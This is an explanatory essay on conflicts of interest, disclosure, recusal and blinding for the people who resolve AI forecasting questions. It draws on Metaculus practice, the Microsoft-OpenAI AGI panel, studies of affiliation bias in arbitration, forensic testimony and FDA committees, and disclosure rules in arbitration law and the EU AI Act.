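# Conflict-of-interest rules, recusal and blinding for judges of AI forecasts

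## Who judges AI forecasts, and what they may stand to gain

Judges of AI forecasts are the people, or sometimes the AI models, who decide how a prediction about artificial intelligence turned out. Some predictions hardly need a judge, since anyone can look up whether a company released a product by a certain date. Others, such as whether a machine can "do a job" or has "matched" human experts, require someone to weigh the evidence. The people who know enough to do this well often work for AI companies, own shares in them, take research money from them, or have publicly predicted the answer. Such a tie or stake is a conflict of interest if it could lead a judge to decide on something other than the evidence. Rules on conflicts cover what judges must reveal, when they must stay out of a ruling, and which facts the organisers should keep from them.

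### Questions, resolutions and rulings

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a deadline and written criteria for settling it. It usually takes the form "Will X happen by date Y?" On Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, people answer with a probability, which they can revise until the question closes. An administrator later declares the official answer, called the resolution, and the platform uses it to score everyone's forecasts. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract because forecasters who take part accept them as the basis for their scores.

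A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous is for cases where nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled is for cases where the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Forecasters receive no score on Ambiguous or Annulled questions. Metaculus may also correct a resolution that later proves mistaken.

Forecasters therefore have a stake in every resolution. In a worked example from Metaculus, a question runs for five days and resolves Yes. Alex, who put the chance at 80% throughout, gains 70 points on one of the platform's scales. Cedar, who joined a day late and stayed at 20%, loses 68. If the question had resolved No, Alex would have lost points and Cedar would have gained them. Points sometimes bring prize money, as in the 2025 contest with a $10,000 prize pool that Metaculus ran with the blog Astral Codex Ten.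 On a prediction market, where participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, the resolution directly determines who gets paid.

Most forecasting questions take little judgment to resolve. When Metaculus asked for the average number of initial US jobless claims in July 2021, the answer was 395 thousand, the figure reported by the official source. Questions about AI often have no such source. Suppose that in 2000 someone forecast that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system, makes it very plausible that this was possible by 2020. But if nobody has built the Othello program, the forecast read literally was wrong. A better question would be whether, with 2020 technology and a stated budget, one could be more than 95% confident of success. Experts have to judge that, because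 no database records the answer.

Judges face other difficulties besides counterfactuals like this one. When researchers abandon one benchmark (a standard test of AI performance) for another, someone must decide whether a result on the new test is equivalent to the result forecasters had in mind on the old one. A question may require that a system learn without "hard-coded domain knowledge", and practitioners can disagree about what counts as such knowledge. Some questions are about an assessment by design, such as how plausible a particular research programme will look in three years.

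Judges make two kinds of rulings. They decide whether the event happened, and they grade how good the forecast was. If the forecaster gave a probability and the question has resolved, the grade can be calculated. But many well-known predictions about AI come from essays and interviews and include no number. Metaculus collects predictions by public figures and links them to its own questions, even when the two do not match exactly. Anyone grading a prediction without a number has to decide what its author meant, which parts mattered, and how close a miss must be to deserve credit. A judge's own hopes can influence each of these choices, probably more than they can influence a yes-or-no ruling on tightly written criteria.

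### The Parallel Forecast council

In 2019 Parallel Forecast, an organisation run by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to make rulings of this kind for any forecasting project that wanted them. A grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, supported the work. The founders planned for at least five members at first and perhaps twenty or more later. Members needed a technical background in AI, at the level of a PhD student or above, and some understanding of forecasting. They were to come from a range of organisations and research fields.

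The council was to meet about once a quarter. For each batch of questions, a member would spend an hour assessing the questions and two hours settling resolutions, plus some overhead, for a symbolic fee. Members would sign a public pledge to answer as well as they could, and they would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. The council's membership would be public, but its discussions might take place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Members would not have to explain their votes.

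The published plan had no rule on conflicts of interest. Its closest safeguard was to draw members from different organisations, which stops a single employer from filling the panel but does little about a conflict affecting one member's vote. Outsiders could look up where a member worked, but they had no way to learn about shares, consulting fees or private bets. The founders' own examples show how a conflict could arise. One sample question was how to compare later programs with OpenAI Five, the system that the AI company OpenAI built to play the video game *Dota 2*, and the founders listed OpenAI among the organisations with forecasting projects that the council might serve. An OpenAI researcher could have met every condition of membership. The plan left open whether that researcher should vote on the *Dota* question, even though three votes are enough to decide a question on a panel of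 five.

Parallel's staff also had influence. They were to choose which requests reached the council when there were too many, and to prepare the reading for each meeting. A secretariat, the staff who run a panel's procedure without voting, can tilt a ruling through its choice of evidence. The plan did not address the ties of either the staff or the council members.

The founders called the first round experimental and expected to learn from it. They set no upper limit on membership because they could draw lots for who would vote on each question. Drawing lots would also have made it easy for a judge to step aside. With a pool of twenty and a panel of five, for example, an organiser can leave out a member with a stake and still fill every seat.

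### Metaculus and its Resolution Councils

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils to make ambiguous outcomes less likely on important questions, meaning those that its staff feel could rank in the top 1% on the platform for impact. A council is one or more people, identified in the resolution criteria, who have the authority to choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. If a member is unavailable when it is time to resolve the question, Metaculus may pick a suitable replacement.

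The platform's published account of these councils doesn't cover what conflicts of interest members should disclose or when they should withdraw. The power to replace a member would help if one did withdraw, but its wording covers only availability. Naming the judge when a question opens usefully tells forecasters whose judgment they are predicting. On long-range questions, however, a judge with no ties at the start may have joined an AI lab by the time the question closes, which a single check at the start would miss.

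Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* do encourage forecasters to mention any potential conflict of interest when they discuss how a question should resolve. The guidelines call this "good form" and offer a model sentence: "I will win X points if this question resolves as I suggest it should". The advice appears in a list of etiquette, alongside requests for good spelling and civil language. Separate moderation rules cover conduct such as abuse and impersonation, for which users can lose their comments or accounts.

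The model disclosure sentence is rather well drafted. It gives the size and direction of the stake, which readers need to discount an argument. But it covers only points and applies only to commenters. A forecaster who argues for Yes in the comments is expected to disclose a fifty-point stake, while the person who rules on the question faces no comparable published expectation about an employer or a shareholding.

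### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI attached much larger stakes than points and reputation to an expert panel. The panel was part of a commercial contract and had no forecasters to score, but its task, like that of judges of AI forecasts, was to decide whether AI had crossed a loosely defined threshold.

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and under the original arrangement its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but this wording became public only when the contract appeared as a court exhibit (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026)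 cites press reports from December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Both companies had money at stake in the decision, but until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025).

The new agreement took the last word away from OpenAI. If the company declared AGI, OpenAI (2025) announced, an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. A good deal hung on the panel's answer:

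- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service as host for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.

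Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products were safer. They ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

The revenue share was 20%, and Muppidi and Holmes, in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, estimated that OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion under it through 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a Yes and Microsoft from a No. Microsoft also held roughly 27% of OpenAI at the time of the October agreement. For every dollar of revenue share that a Yes cut off, it would have recovered perhaps 27 cents through the value of its stake, leaving it about 73 cents worse off. A panelist with Microsoft shares and a panelist with OpenAI shares would thus have had opposite incentives, and a declaration of "investments in AI" would not have shown which incentive a panelist had.

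The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the two companies would appoint the panel themselves and had named neither its members nor its criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that there were no public standards and that the companies with the most at stake would be "making the call". The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because two appointing parties with opposed interests each have a reason to keep the other's friends off a panel. The secrecy is harder to defend. OpenAI called the panel independent without explaining what independence required, such as whether a member could own shares in either company or would have to publish reasons, so nobody outside could check the claim.

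In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. An amended agreement announced on April 27 made that process moot (OpenAI, 2026). The revenue share now continues through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the panel, and Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, but Reuters could not verify the report (Palyekar, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*).

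The companies had replaced a judgment about AI with dates and a sum of money. That lets parties to a contract avoid the problem of conflicted judges, but it doesn't help forecasters, who want the judgment itself.

### An invented panel for 2030

In a hypothetical case, forecasters have given probabilities that by the end of 2030 AI could do a remote software engineer's job as well as the median engineer. A panel of seven judges will rule by majority vote. The word "could" makes the question partly counterfactual, since employers may not have tried replacing engineers with AI even if it would work. The judges must also decide whether the job includes months of getting to know one firm's code and customers, and whether the median engineer works unaided or already uses AI all day.

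Five of the candidates for the panel know the subject well, and each has a tie.

| Candidate | Tie or stake | What the ruling could affect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works at an AI lab and owns $2 million of its unlisted shares | The value of the shares; A's standing at work |
| B | Professor with $300,000 in index funds and a grant that a lab pays for | Mainly the prospects of further funding |
| C | Critic who has bet $10,000 at even odds on No | $10,000 won on No, $10,000 lost on Yes |
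| D | Former lab employee under a confidentiality agreement | How far D can explain a vote or disclose past ties |
| E | Forecaster with a recorded forecast on this question | E's own score and reputation |

C's stake is the easiest to measure, since one ruling would leave C $20,000 better off than the other. A would have as much at stake if the lab's shares were worth 1% more after one ruling than after the other, though nobody can say in advance whether a panel's decision would move the value of an unlisted company by 1%, or at all. A 1% difference in B's index funds would come to $3,000, but the ruling would have to move a whole market to cause it. B's grant is probably a more serious tie than the funds, but the stake it creates is hard to put in dollars. D may have no money at stake, but D's agreement may cover exactly the facts that other people would need in order to judge D's impartiality.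 C and E have each committed themselves to a view of the answer, which might sway them even if no money or points were involved.

One judge on a panel of seven can have more influence than a one-seventh share of the vote. If the other six each voted independently and were equally likely to choose Yes or No, they would split three to three in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 31% of the time, and the seventh judge would decide the outcome. Real judges look at the same evidence, so their votes will tend to agree and an even split may be rarer. But a well-informed judge with a stake in the outcome can also persuade colleagues before anyone votes, which the calculation leaves out.

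The organiser could turn all five away, but the panel would then know less about AI and software. Four safeguards are less drastic. Disclosure, a judge's statement of ties and stakes, is meant to let the organiser, the forecasters or the public object to a judge or discount a vote. Recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a particular ruling, is meant to keep the judge's stake out of that decision while leaving the judge free to rule on others. Blinding is meant to withhold facts that could bias a judge, such as who made a forecast or who gains from a ruling, though C would still know about C's own bet. Published reasons are meant to let outsiders test a ruling against the evidence, whatever outcome the judges privately hoped for.

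## How far jobs, payments and appointments sway expert judges

When a lab employee rules that AI can do an engineer's job, their salary and shares may have influenced the ruling, or they may have joined the lab because they already expected rapid progress. The vote is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. An affiliation effect is a shift in a judge's view from working for one side or being appointed by it. A selection effect is a panel's lean that results when each side picks judges who already agree with it.

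Researchers can't assign people at random to jobs at AI labs, so the best evidence comes from law and medicine. In some experiments, researchers told each expert which side they were working for, choosing the side at random. Other studies compared the votes of real committee members with their declared financial ties.

### Arbitrators who know who appointed them

In international arbitration, private judges settle disputes, such as those between a foreign investor and a government. A tribunal usually has three members. Each party appoints one and the third is chosen in a more neutral way, but all three are supposed to be impartial. Past cases can't show whether the appointment itself sways an arbitrator, because parties choose carefully and may pick arbitrators who already lean their way. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, avoided this problem by running survey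 experiments on professional arbitrators. They described an imaginary dispute and randomly told participants either that one of the parties had appointed them or that they didn't know who had.

*The David Effect* (2017), a companion paper by the same two researchers, describes the imaginary case. An investor accuses a government of unfair treatment and expropriation, and the tribunal has already decided unanimously who wins. The participant decides only whether each side should pay its own legal costs or the loser should reimburse some or all of the winner's. Puig and Strezhnev chose costs because arbitrators have wide discretion over them and little precedent to follow. If the law had settled the question, nearly all participants would have given the same answer.

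Puig's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Wolters Kluwer), a study with 266 participants, found that when arbitrators believed one party had appointed them, they were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. The appointing party was fictional, so they had no fee to earn from it and no prospect of another appointment. A lab might therefore gain an advantage merely by nominating a judge, which an organiser who worries only about salaries and shares would overlook.

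For *The David Effect*, Puig and Strezhnev sent 28,832 emails, many of them to dead addresses, and 257 people completed the survey. About 16% of them had arbitrated disputes between investors and states, and a large majority had arbitrated commercial cases. Random assignment makes the comparison among these people fair, but those who ignored the email might have responded differently.

The survey also found that arbitrators were about 14 percentage points less likely to make each side pay its own costs when the winner came from a poorer country. Puig and Strezhnev attribute this bias to sympathy for underdogs. A judge of AI forecasts might feel a similar sympathy for a small company or a lone critic, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal it.

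### Forensic experts who think one side hired them

Unlike the arbitrators, who knew their case was imaginary, the experts in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) believed their work was real. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files, and led some to think they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

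Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers deceived the experts. They offered free training in two standard risk-assessment tools to experts who would return a few weeks later to score files for $100 each. When the experts returned, a retired lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes as a representative of one side or the other. They then all scored the same files, which came from real past cases. Only four of the 108 experts guessed what was going on.

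Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores on both sides followed bell curves of equal width, a difference that large would mean that a randomly picked prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly picked defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

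On a checklist for psychopathic traits, where a score of 30 usually marks an offender as dangerous, the average scores from prosecution and defence experts were about three points apart. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that can put the same person on either side of the threshold. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

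The experts didn't notice the effect in themselves. After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Experts in the public sector named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. Murrie also stressed, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every participant gave biased scores. So a judge who sincerely promises to ignore a tie may or may not be able to, and neither the judge nor the organiser has a good way of knowing.

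The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's discretion. The arbitration result fits this pattern, because it came from a question that the rules leave almost entirely open. Judges of AI forecasts also have considerable discretion when the criteria contain phrases like "as well as the median engineer". Tighter criteria would probably make the question clearer and reduce the effect of a judge's ties to an interested party.

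### Attempts to repeat and to reduce the effect

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant learned from a letter and a summary of a phone call that either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court wanted the assessment. Everyone then read the same deliberately ambiguous file and rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100.

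Among participants who used the ordinary German procedure, the average rating was 28 for those working for the victim's side, 24 for the court and 22 for the defence. An affiliation effect would produce this order, but across the whole experiment the differences just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). When participants listed the evidence they had found most compelling, those working for the defence leaned further towards evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's side, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.047).

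Those two results differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The researchers had planned for 206 participants but could not find enough who knew the field, so they may have missed a modest effect on the ratings. The pressure was also weaker than in Murrie's experiment, since participants got a letter and a voucher worth a few euros, while Murrie's had a lawyer in the room and were paid $400. Still, Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies of this kind that used the same letters, and one of them found an affiliation effect. An organiser should expect a tie to one side to sway some judges on some questions, but shouldn't assume that every judge with such a tie will vote for the side that hired them.

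Structured reasoning did not help. Half of the German participants used a method that intelligence analysts use to avoid tunnel vision. They filled in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with three competing explanations, then favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. This made no significant difference to the ratings or choice of evidence. The earlier experiments had asked experts to consider both sides or alternative scenarios, with little or no success. A panel may have other reasons to use a checklist, but it would be unwise to seat a conflicted judge on the assumption that a checklist will prevent bias.

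### Judges who lean before anyone appoints them

Because Murrie and colleagues assigned the sides at random, experts' earlier opinions cannot explain the gap in their scores. Experts in real cases are not assigned to sides at random, and Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked whether their attitudes affect which side they will work for. The 206 forensic psychologists in the analysis all practised where the death penalty was in force. They answered questions about their support for it on a scale from 1 to 9, and said whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court.

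| Would work for | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 140 | 3.33 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Nobody, in capital cases | 42 | 2.69 |
| Defence, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Prosecution, or prosecution and court | 0 | none |

The strongest opponents of the death penalty were thus more likely to turn the prosecution down. But this self-selection moves the averages only a little. A prosecutor could choose among the 140 who would work for anyone. A defence lawyer could also choose among the 18 who would refuse the prosecution, and including them lowers the average support in the defence's pool from 3.33 to about 3.18. A lawyer who knew the experts' individual scores could gain more by choosing within the 140, who look neutral as a group but had scores from 1.00 to 6.33. Neal measured attitudes and willingness to take a case, so the survey doesn't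 show that the attitudes would change an expert's findings.

Not telling judges who appointed them can reduce an affiliation effect, but it doesn't stop appointers from choosing people who already agree with them. Suppose a lab fills three seats on the 2030 panel with people convinced that the answer is Yes, and a group of critics fills three with people convinced that it is No. Even if the organiser conceals who chose whom, all six still hold those opinions, and if they vote accordingly, the seventh judge decides the result.

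To keep either side from choosing the judges, an organiser could draw them by lot from a list that neither side controls. Murrie similarly suggested to PBS that courts appoint experts themselves, so that neither side hires them. But judges drawn by lot would still reflect any bias in the list. In Neal's survey, the 42 psychologists who refused all work on capital cases were more opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who accepted all of it. If researchers who think little of AI forecasting decline to join a panel, those who remain may lean in its favour, even though nobody chose them for that view.

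A job is harder to deal with than an appointment. Candidate A, the lab employee with $2 million in shares, will know who pays the salary no matter how the organiser fills the seat. Choosing judges by lottery or hiding who appointed them would do little about that tie, and the direct remedy is to keep A out of the ruling.

### How good is the evidence from arbitration?

Critics who want parties to stop appointing arbitrators often cite dissents. The arbitration scholar Albert Jan van den Berg found that dissents by party-appointed arbitrators in investment cases almost always favoured the appointing party. Puig later examined 54 separate opinions by party-appointed arbitrators and found that 35 favoured the appointing party, 19 were unclear and none went against it.

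*Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023, *Harvard International Law Journal*) calls most of the empirical claims about these arbitrators "deeply flawed". Its harshest criticism is of the dissent studies by van den Berg and Puig. Both counted every separate opinion as a dissent, although some such opinions agree with the result and add only a minor point. Such an opinion may even hurt the appointing party by making the award harder to challenge. Both studies also paid little attention to how rare separate opinions are. Tribunals were unanimous in 78% of van den Berg's cases and about 84% of Puig's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arbitrators always vote for the party that appointed them.

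The point about unanimity is fair, but it doesn't rule out bias, since some arbitrators may avoid dissenting to protect their careers. Rogers cites work by Strezhnev in which arbitrators who had dissented went on to receive fewer appointments as chair. The 35-to-nil split among the opinions that Puig could classify is also too lopsided to be chance, but it doesn't establish the cause. A party that picks an arbitrator for a known legal philosophy will see dissents in its favour even if the arbitrator feels no loyalty to it.

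Rogers is less critical of the experiment by Puig and Strezhnev, calling it "interesting and important", but doubts that its result applies to real cases. Rogers quotes the legal scholar Susan Franck, who contrasts a survey of 30 to 40 minutes with the two or three years spent on a case. Real arbitrators hear far more evidence and must defend their views to two colleagues, which may weaken the effect, but they also receive fees and may hope for more work, which may strengthen it. The 20-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a real arbitrator's vote would change.

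Another objection is that researchers can't know the correct outcome of a case, and so can't measure departures from it. This is a reasonable objection to studies of past awards, but it applies much less to a randomised experiment, where everyone gets the same facts and only the appointer or employer differs. A difference between the groups is then evidence of influence even if nobody knows which answer was right. Murrie's experiment also largely avoids the complaint about hypothetical cases, since its participants believed that real offenders would be affected. Rogers' criticism therefore does little to weaken the evidence that an affiliation effect exists, though the size of the effect in practice remains uncertain.

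Rogers argues for keeping party-appointed arbitrators, without claiming that they are free of bias. In Rogers's view, a tribunal of agreeable colleagues can settle too quickly on a poor answer, and arbitrators chosen by opposed parties will challenge it. This defence depends on both sides being represented, so it doesn't support a panel on which several judges have ties to AI labs and nobody has a reason to argue the other way.

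### Votes on drug advisory committees

Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come closer to a forecasting panel in that outside experts, many with ties to the industry, look at technical evidence and vote. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, compared members' declared conflicts with their votes at the agency's drug committee meetings about particular products from 2001 to 2004.

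Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) reported a relative risk of 1.1 for any conflict, so if 60 of every 100 members without a conflict voted for a drug, about 66 of every 100 with one would. The researchers said nobody would tolerate that much bias in a jury. The voting analysis used small samples, and members may not have declared every conflict, so the true relationship could be weaker or stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that more than a quarter of members had financial ties to industry, but that none of the final results in the 221 meetings would have changed if those members had not voted.

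*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers the voting and declared interests of 1,379 committee members. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour, especially if they sat on the company's advisory boards. Members with ties to many companies did not favour industry on average.

A member who advises several rival companies has less reason to please any one of them, and may even have reason to keep a competitor's drug off the market. But selection could produce the same pattern if companies recruit advisers who already think well of their products. Neither FDA study assigned ties at random, so neither can separate the effect of incentives from that of selection.

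The finding about multiple ties may not always apply to AI. Two drug companies can have opposite interests in the approval of one drug, but several AI labs might all benefit from a ruling that AI can do a software engineer's job, because it would advertise what they all sell. A consultant to four labs would then have four ties favoring the same ruling. On a question about which lab's model performs best, those ties might roughly cancel out. Candidate B, the professor, has a grant from a single lab, which resembles the exclusive ties that worried Pham-Kanter.

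Financial ties can also run through an intermediary. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has given less attention to representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies than to conflicts among its scientific members. A judge from a non-profit that depends on a lab's donations would have a similar tie to the lab, but no payment from it to declare.

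Removing conflicted members would have left the FDA results unchanged, but that gives an organiser little reassurance, because a lean changes the outcome only when the vote is close. Suppose the judges on the seven-seat panel vote independently, and those without ties each have an even chance of voting Yes. If one judge's tie raises that judge's chance of voting Yes from 50% to 70%, a shift the size of the one in the arbitration experiment, the chance of a Yes ruling rises from 50% to 56%. With a relative risk of 1.1, as in the FDA study, the chance of a Yes ruling would rise to just under 52%. Three judges with the larger lean would raise it to 69%, while two judges with equal and opposite leans would leave it at 50%.

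Like the earlier calculation for this panel, these figures leave out shared evidence and persuasion, but they roughly indicate how serious different conflicts are. If one judge among seven has a tie, the problem for the outcome is modest, though the problem for public trust is perhaps larger. If several judges have ties in the same direction, the problem is serious.

### Lab employees' forecasts

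Comparing the forecasts of lab staff with those of everyone else may not show how much affiliation biases AI researchers. Suppose a survey asked about the 2030 software question, and lab employees put the chance of Yes at 70% on average while university researchers put it at 45%. The 25-point gap would not necessarily be the size of the affiliation effect.

Some of the gap could arise because people who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join a lab, just as the psychologists most opposed to the death penalty were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution. Lab employees may also have used models that the public hasn't seen, in which case the outsiders' forecast may be the one that needs correcting. The two groups might also understand the question differently, if lab staff picture an engineer writing code to a clear specification and academics picture one negotiating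 with customers. Money and loyalty could explain the rest of the gap, or none of it.

Resolved questions would help to show which group had been more accurate. If lab staff gave many events a 70% chance and only 45% of them happened, they were too optimistic, but that wouldn't show whether their employer had made them so. Comparing the same people before and after they join a lab rules out differences between those who join and those who don't, but they gain inside information and a salary at the same time. Comparing employees of one lab who hold many shares with those who hold few keeps their information more similar, though the optimists may be the ones who chose to keep their shares.

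A forecast also differs from a ruling because it rests on incomplete evidence. An employee who gave Yes a 70% chance in 2027 may look at the results in 2031 and honestly vote No. Evidence about how experts assess a finished record would help an organiser choose judges more than another survey of what experts expect.

An organiser could collect such evidence by adapting Murrie's design. A lab and a group of critics would jointly commission experts to assess an AI system's work on a set of software tasks. The organiser would randomly assign each expert to work for one of the two sponsors and give every expert the same file. Both sponsors would be real, so the organiser wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Random assignment would make it hard to attribute a gap between the two sets of assessments to the experts' earlier beliefs or inside knowledge. The experiment would measure the influence of a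 short commission, which may well be weaker than that of a career or of $2 million in shares.

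## What judges should disclose, and what disclosure achieves

Organisers can act on a judge's ties only if they know about them, so a disclosure rule must specify what judges reveal, who sees it and when judges must update it. Arbitration has unusually detailed disclosure rules, and official bodies that assess AI have recently written their own.

### The duty in arbitration

The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, first published guidelines on arbitrators' conflicts of interest in 2004. The guidelines have no legal force of their own. Under the current version, *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024), an arbitrator's duty to disclose begins before they accept a case.

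The IBA requires arbitrators to first make "reasonable enquiries" about their own ties, and those who don't can't plead ignorance later. A judge of AI forecasts might need to check what their pension fund holds, ask their spouse about stock options and find out who pays for their department's computers.

Even an arbitrator who feels impartial must disclose any facts that may, "in the eyes of the parties", give rise to doubts about impartiality or independence. Under the guidelines, an arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it. The information goes to the parties, any fellow arbitrators and, if its rules require it, the institution running the case.

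An arbitrator's duty to disclose continues until the case ends. An arbitrator who learns of a new tie must disclose it promptly, even late in the case. Asking the parties at the outset to accept any later conflict doesn't remove this duty. Under such a rule, a judge who joined the 2030 panel in 2027 would have to keep their declaration current until the vote in 2031.

If professional secrecy forbids an arbitrator from disclosing a fact they ought to disclose, they must turn down the appointment or resign. Older versions of the guidelines put this only in the explanatory notes, and the 2024 revision moved it into the rule itself.

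The parties to an arbitration must also report their own relationships with the arbitrator, including those of anyone with a direct economic interest in the result, such as a company paying for the case. A forecasting question has no parties, but an organiser could ask each lab whose systems will be part of the evidence to list its payments to the judges. This would reveal some ties that a judge had forgotten or concealed.

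### Why judges disclose more than would disqualify them

The IBA guidelines use a different test, the reasonable-observer test, for removing an arbitrator. The test is met if a reasonable third person who knew the relevant facts would have justifiable doubts. Doubts are justifiable if that person would conclude that something other than the merits of the case is likely to influence the arbitrator.

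Suppose B's cousin sells office furniture to an AI lab. A forecaster who would lose if the question resolved Yes might find that suspicious, but an informed outsider probably wouldn't. Under the IBA's approach, B should disclose the connection if in doubt, and would almost certainly stay on the panel.

If judges had to disclose only disqualifying ties, each judge would decide alone which ties were disqualifying, and nobody else would know about the others. Disclosing a tie would also mean admitting that it was disqualifying, which would encourage judges to keep quiet. The IBA states that disclosing a tie creates no presumption in favour of removal. Arbitrators who disclose a tie and stay on are claiming that they can still be impartial, and the parties can then examine that claim.

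Under the looser test, each extra disclosure gives a losing side something to complain about. The guidelines limit this with a list of harmless situations that arbitrators need not disclose. The test is harder to apply to a forecasting panel, because an arbitration usually has two parties, while a popular question may have thousands of forecasters, and almost any fact about a judge will raise doubts in at least one of them. A form with fixed questions and one open question at the end is probably more workable than asking judges to imagine every forecaster's suspicions.

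### Halliburton v Chubb and the Arbitration Act 2025

The UK Supreme Court established in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020) that disclosure is a legal duty under English law. Halliburton, a contractor on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, had settled claims over the disaster there and wanted its insurer, Chubb, to pay. Chubb refused, and the dispute went to arbitration. The two sides couldn't agree on a chair, so the High Court appointed Mr Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed.

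Without Halliburton's knowledge, Rokison then accepted appointments in two more cases about the same disaster. Chubb appointed him in one of them, its dispute with the rig's owner, Transocean. When Halliburton found out, it asked the courts to remove him.

The Supreme Court held that Rokison had breached a legal duty by not disclosing the Chubb appointment, but it unanimously refused to remove him. The law on disclosure had been unclear at the time. The Transocean cases had started months after Halliburton's and were likely to end on a preliminary issue, as they did, and Rokison had offered to consider resigning from them if they went further. He had received no secret payment and had shown no sign of ill will.

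The court reached this result by assessing disclosure and bias as of different dates. It assessed the failure to disclose from the time the duty arose, when the overlapping cases might reasonably have suggested bias. It assessed bias on the facts known when Halliburton's application was heard, by which time Rokison had explained the position. Under this approach, a failure to disclose counts as evidence of bias but doesn't prove it.

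Under the judgment, an arbitrator's duty to disclose doesn't override a duty of confidentiality. The people to whom the arbitrator owes confidentiality must consent to the disclosure, though a court may infer their consent from the arbitration agreement and the customs of the field. Lady Arden, one of the five justices, added that an arbitrator can generally name the party common to both cases without identifying anyone else. This limited disclosure may be enough to let the other side ask questions.

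The UK Parliament's *Arbitration Act 2025* (2025) put arbitrators' duty of disclosure into statute from 1 August 2025. Arbitrators must disclose, "as soon as reasonably practical", circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality, including those they ought reasonably to know about. According to the explanatory notes to the *Arbitration Act 2025*, the duty applies from the first approach about a possible appointment, and the parties cannot agree to waive it.

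The English test for disclosure is a little narrower than the IBA's because it depends on what is reasonable rather than on how things look to the parties. It is still easier to meet than the test for removal. An arbitrator must disclose anything that *might* reasonably raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, but a court removes an arbitrator only if a fair-minded and informed observer *would* see a real possibility of bias.

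### What AI expert bodies require

The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 experts to help enforce its AI Act, and the panel's rules on declarations are the most specific of any AI body considered here. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. That would exclude candidate A. Everyone else must declare any interest that might compromise their independence or might reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close family. They must update the declaration before appointment and whenever something changes.

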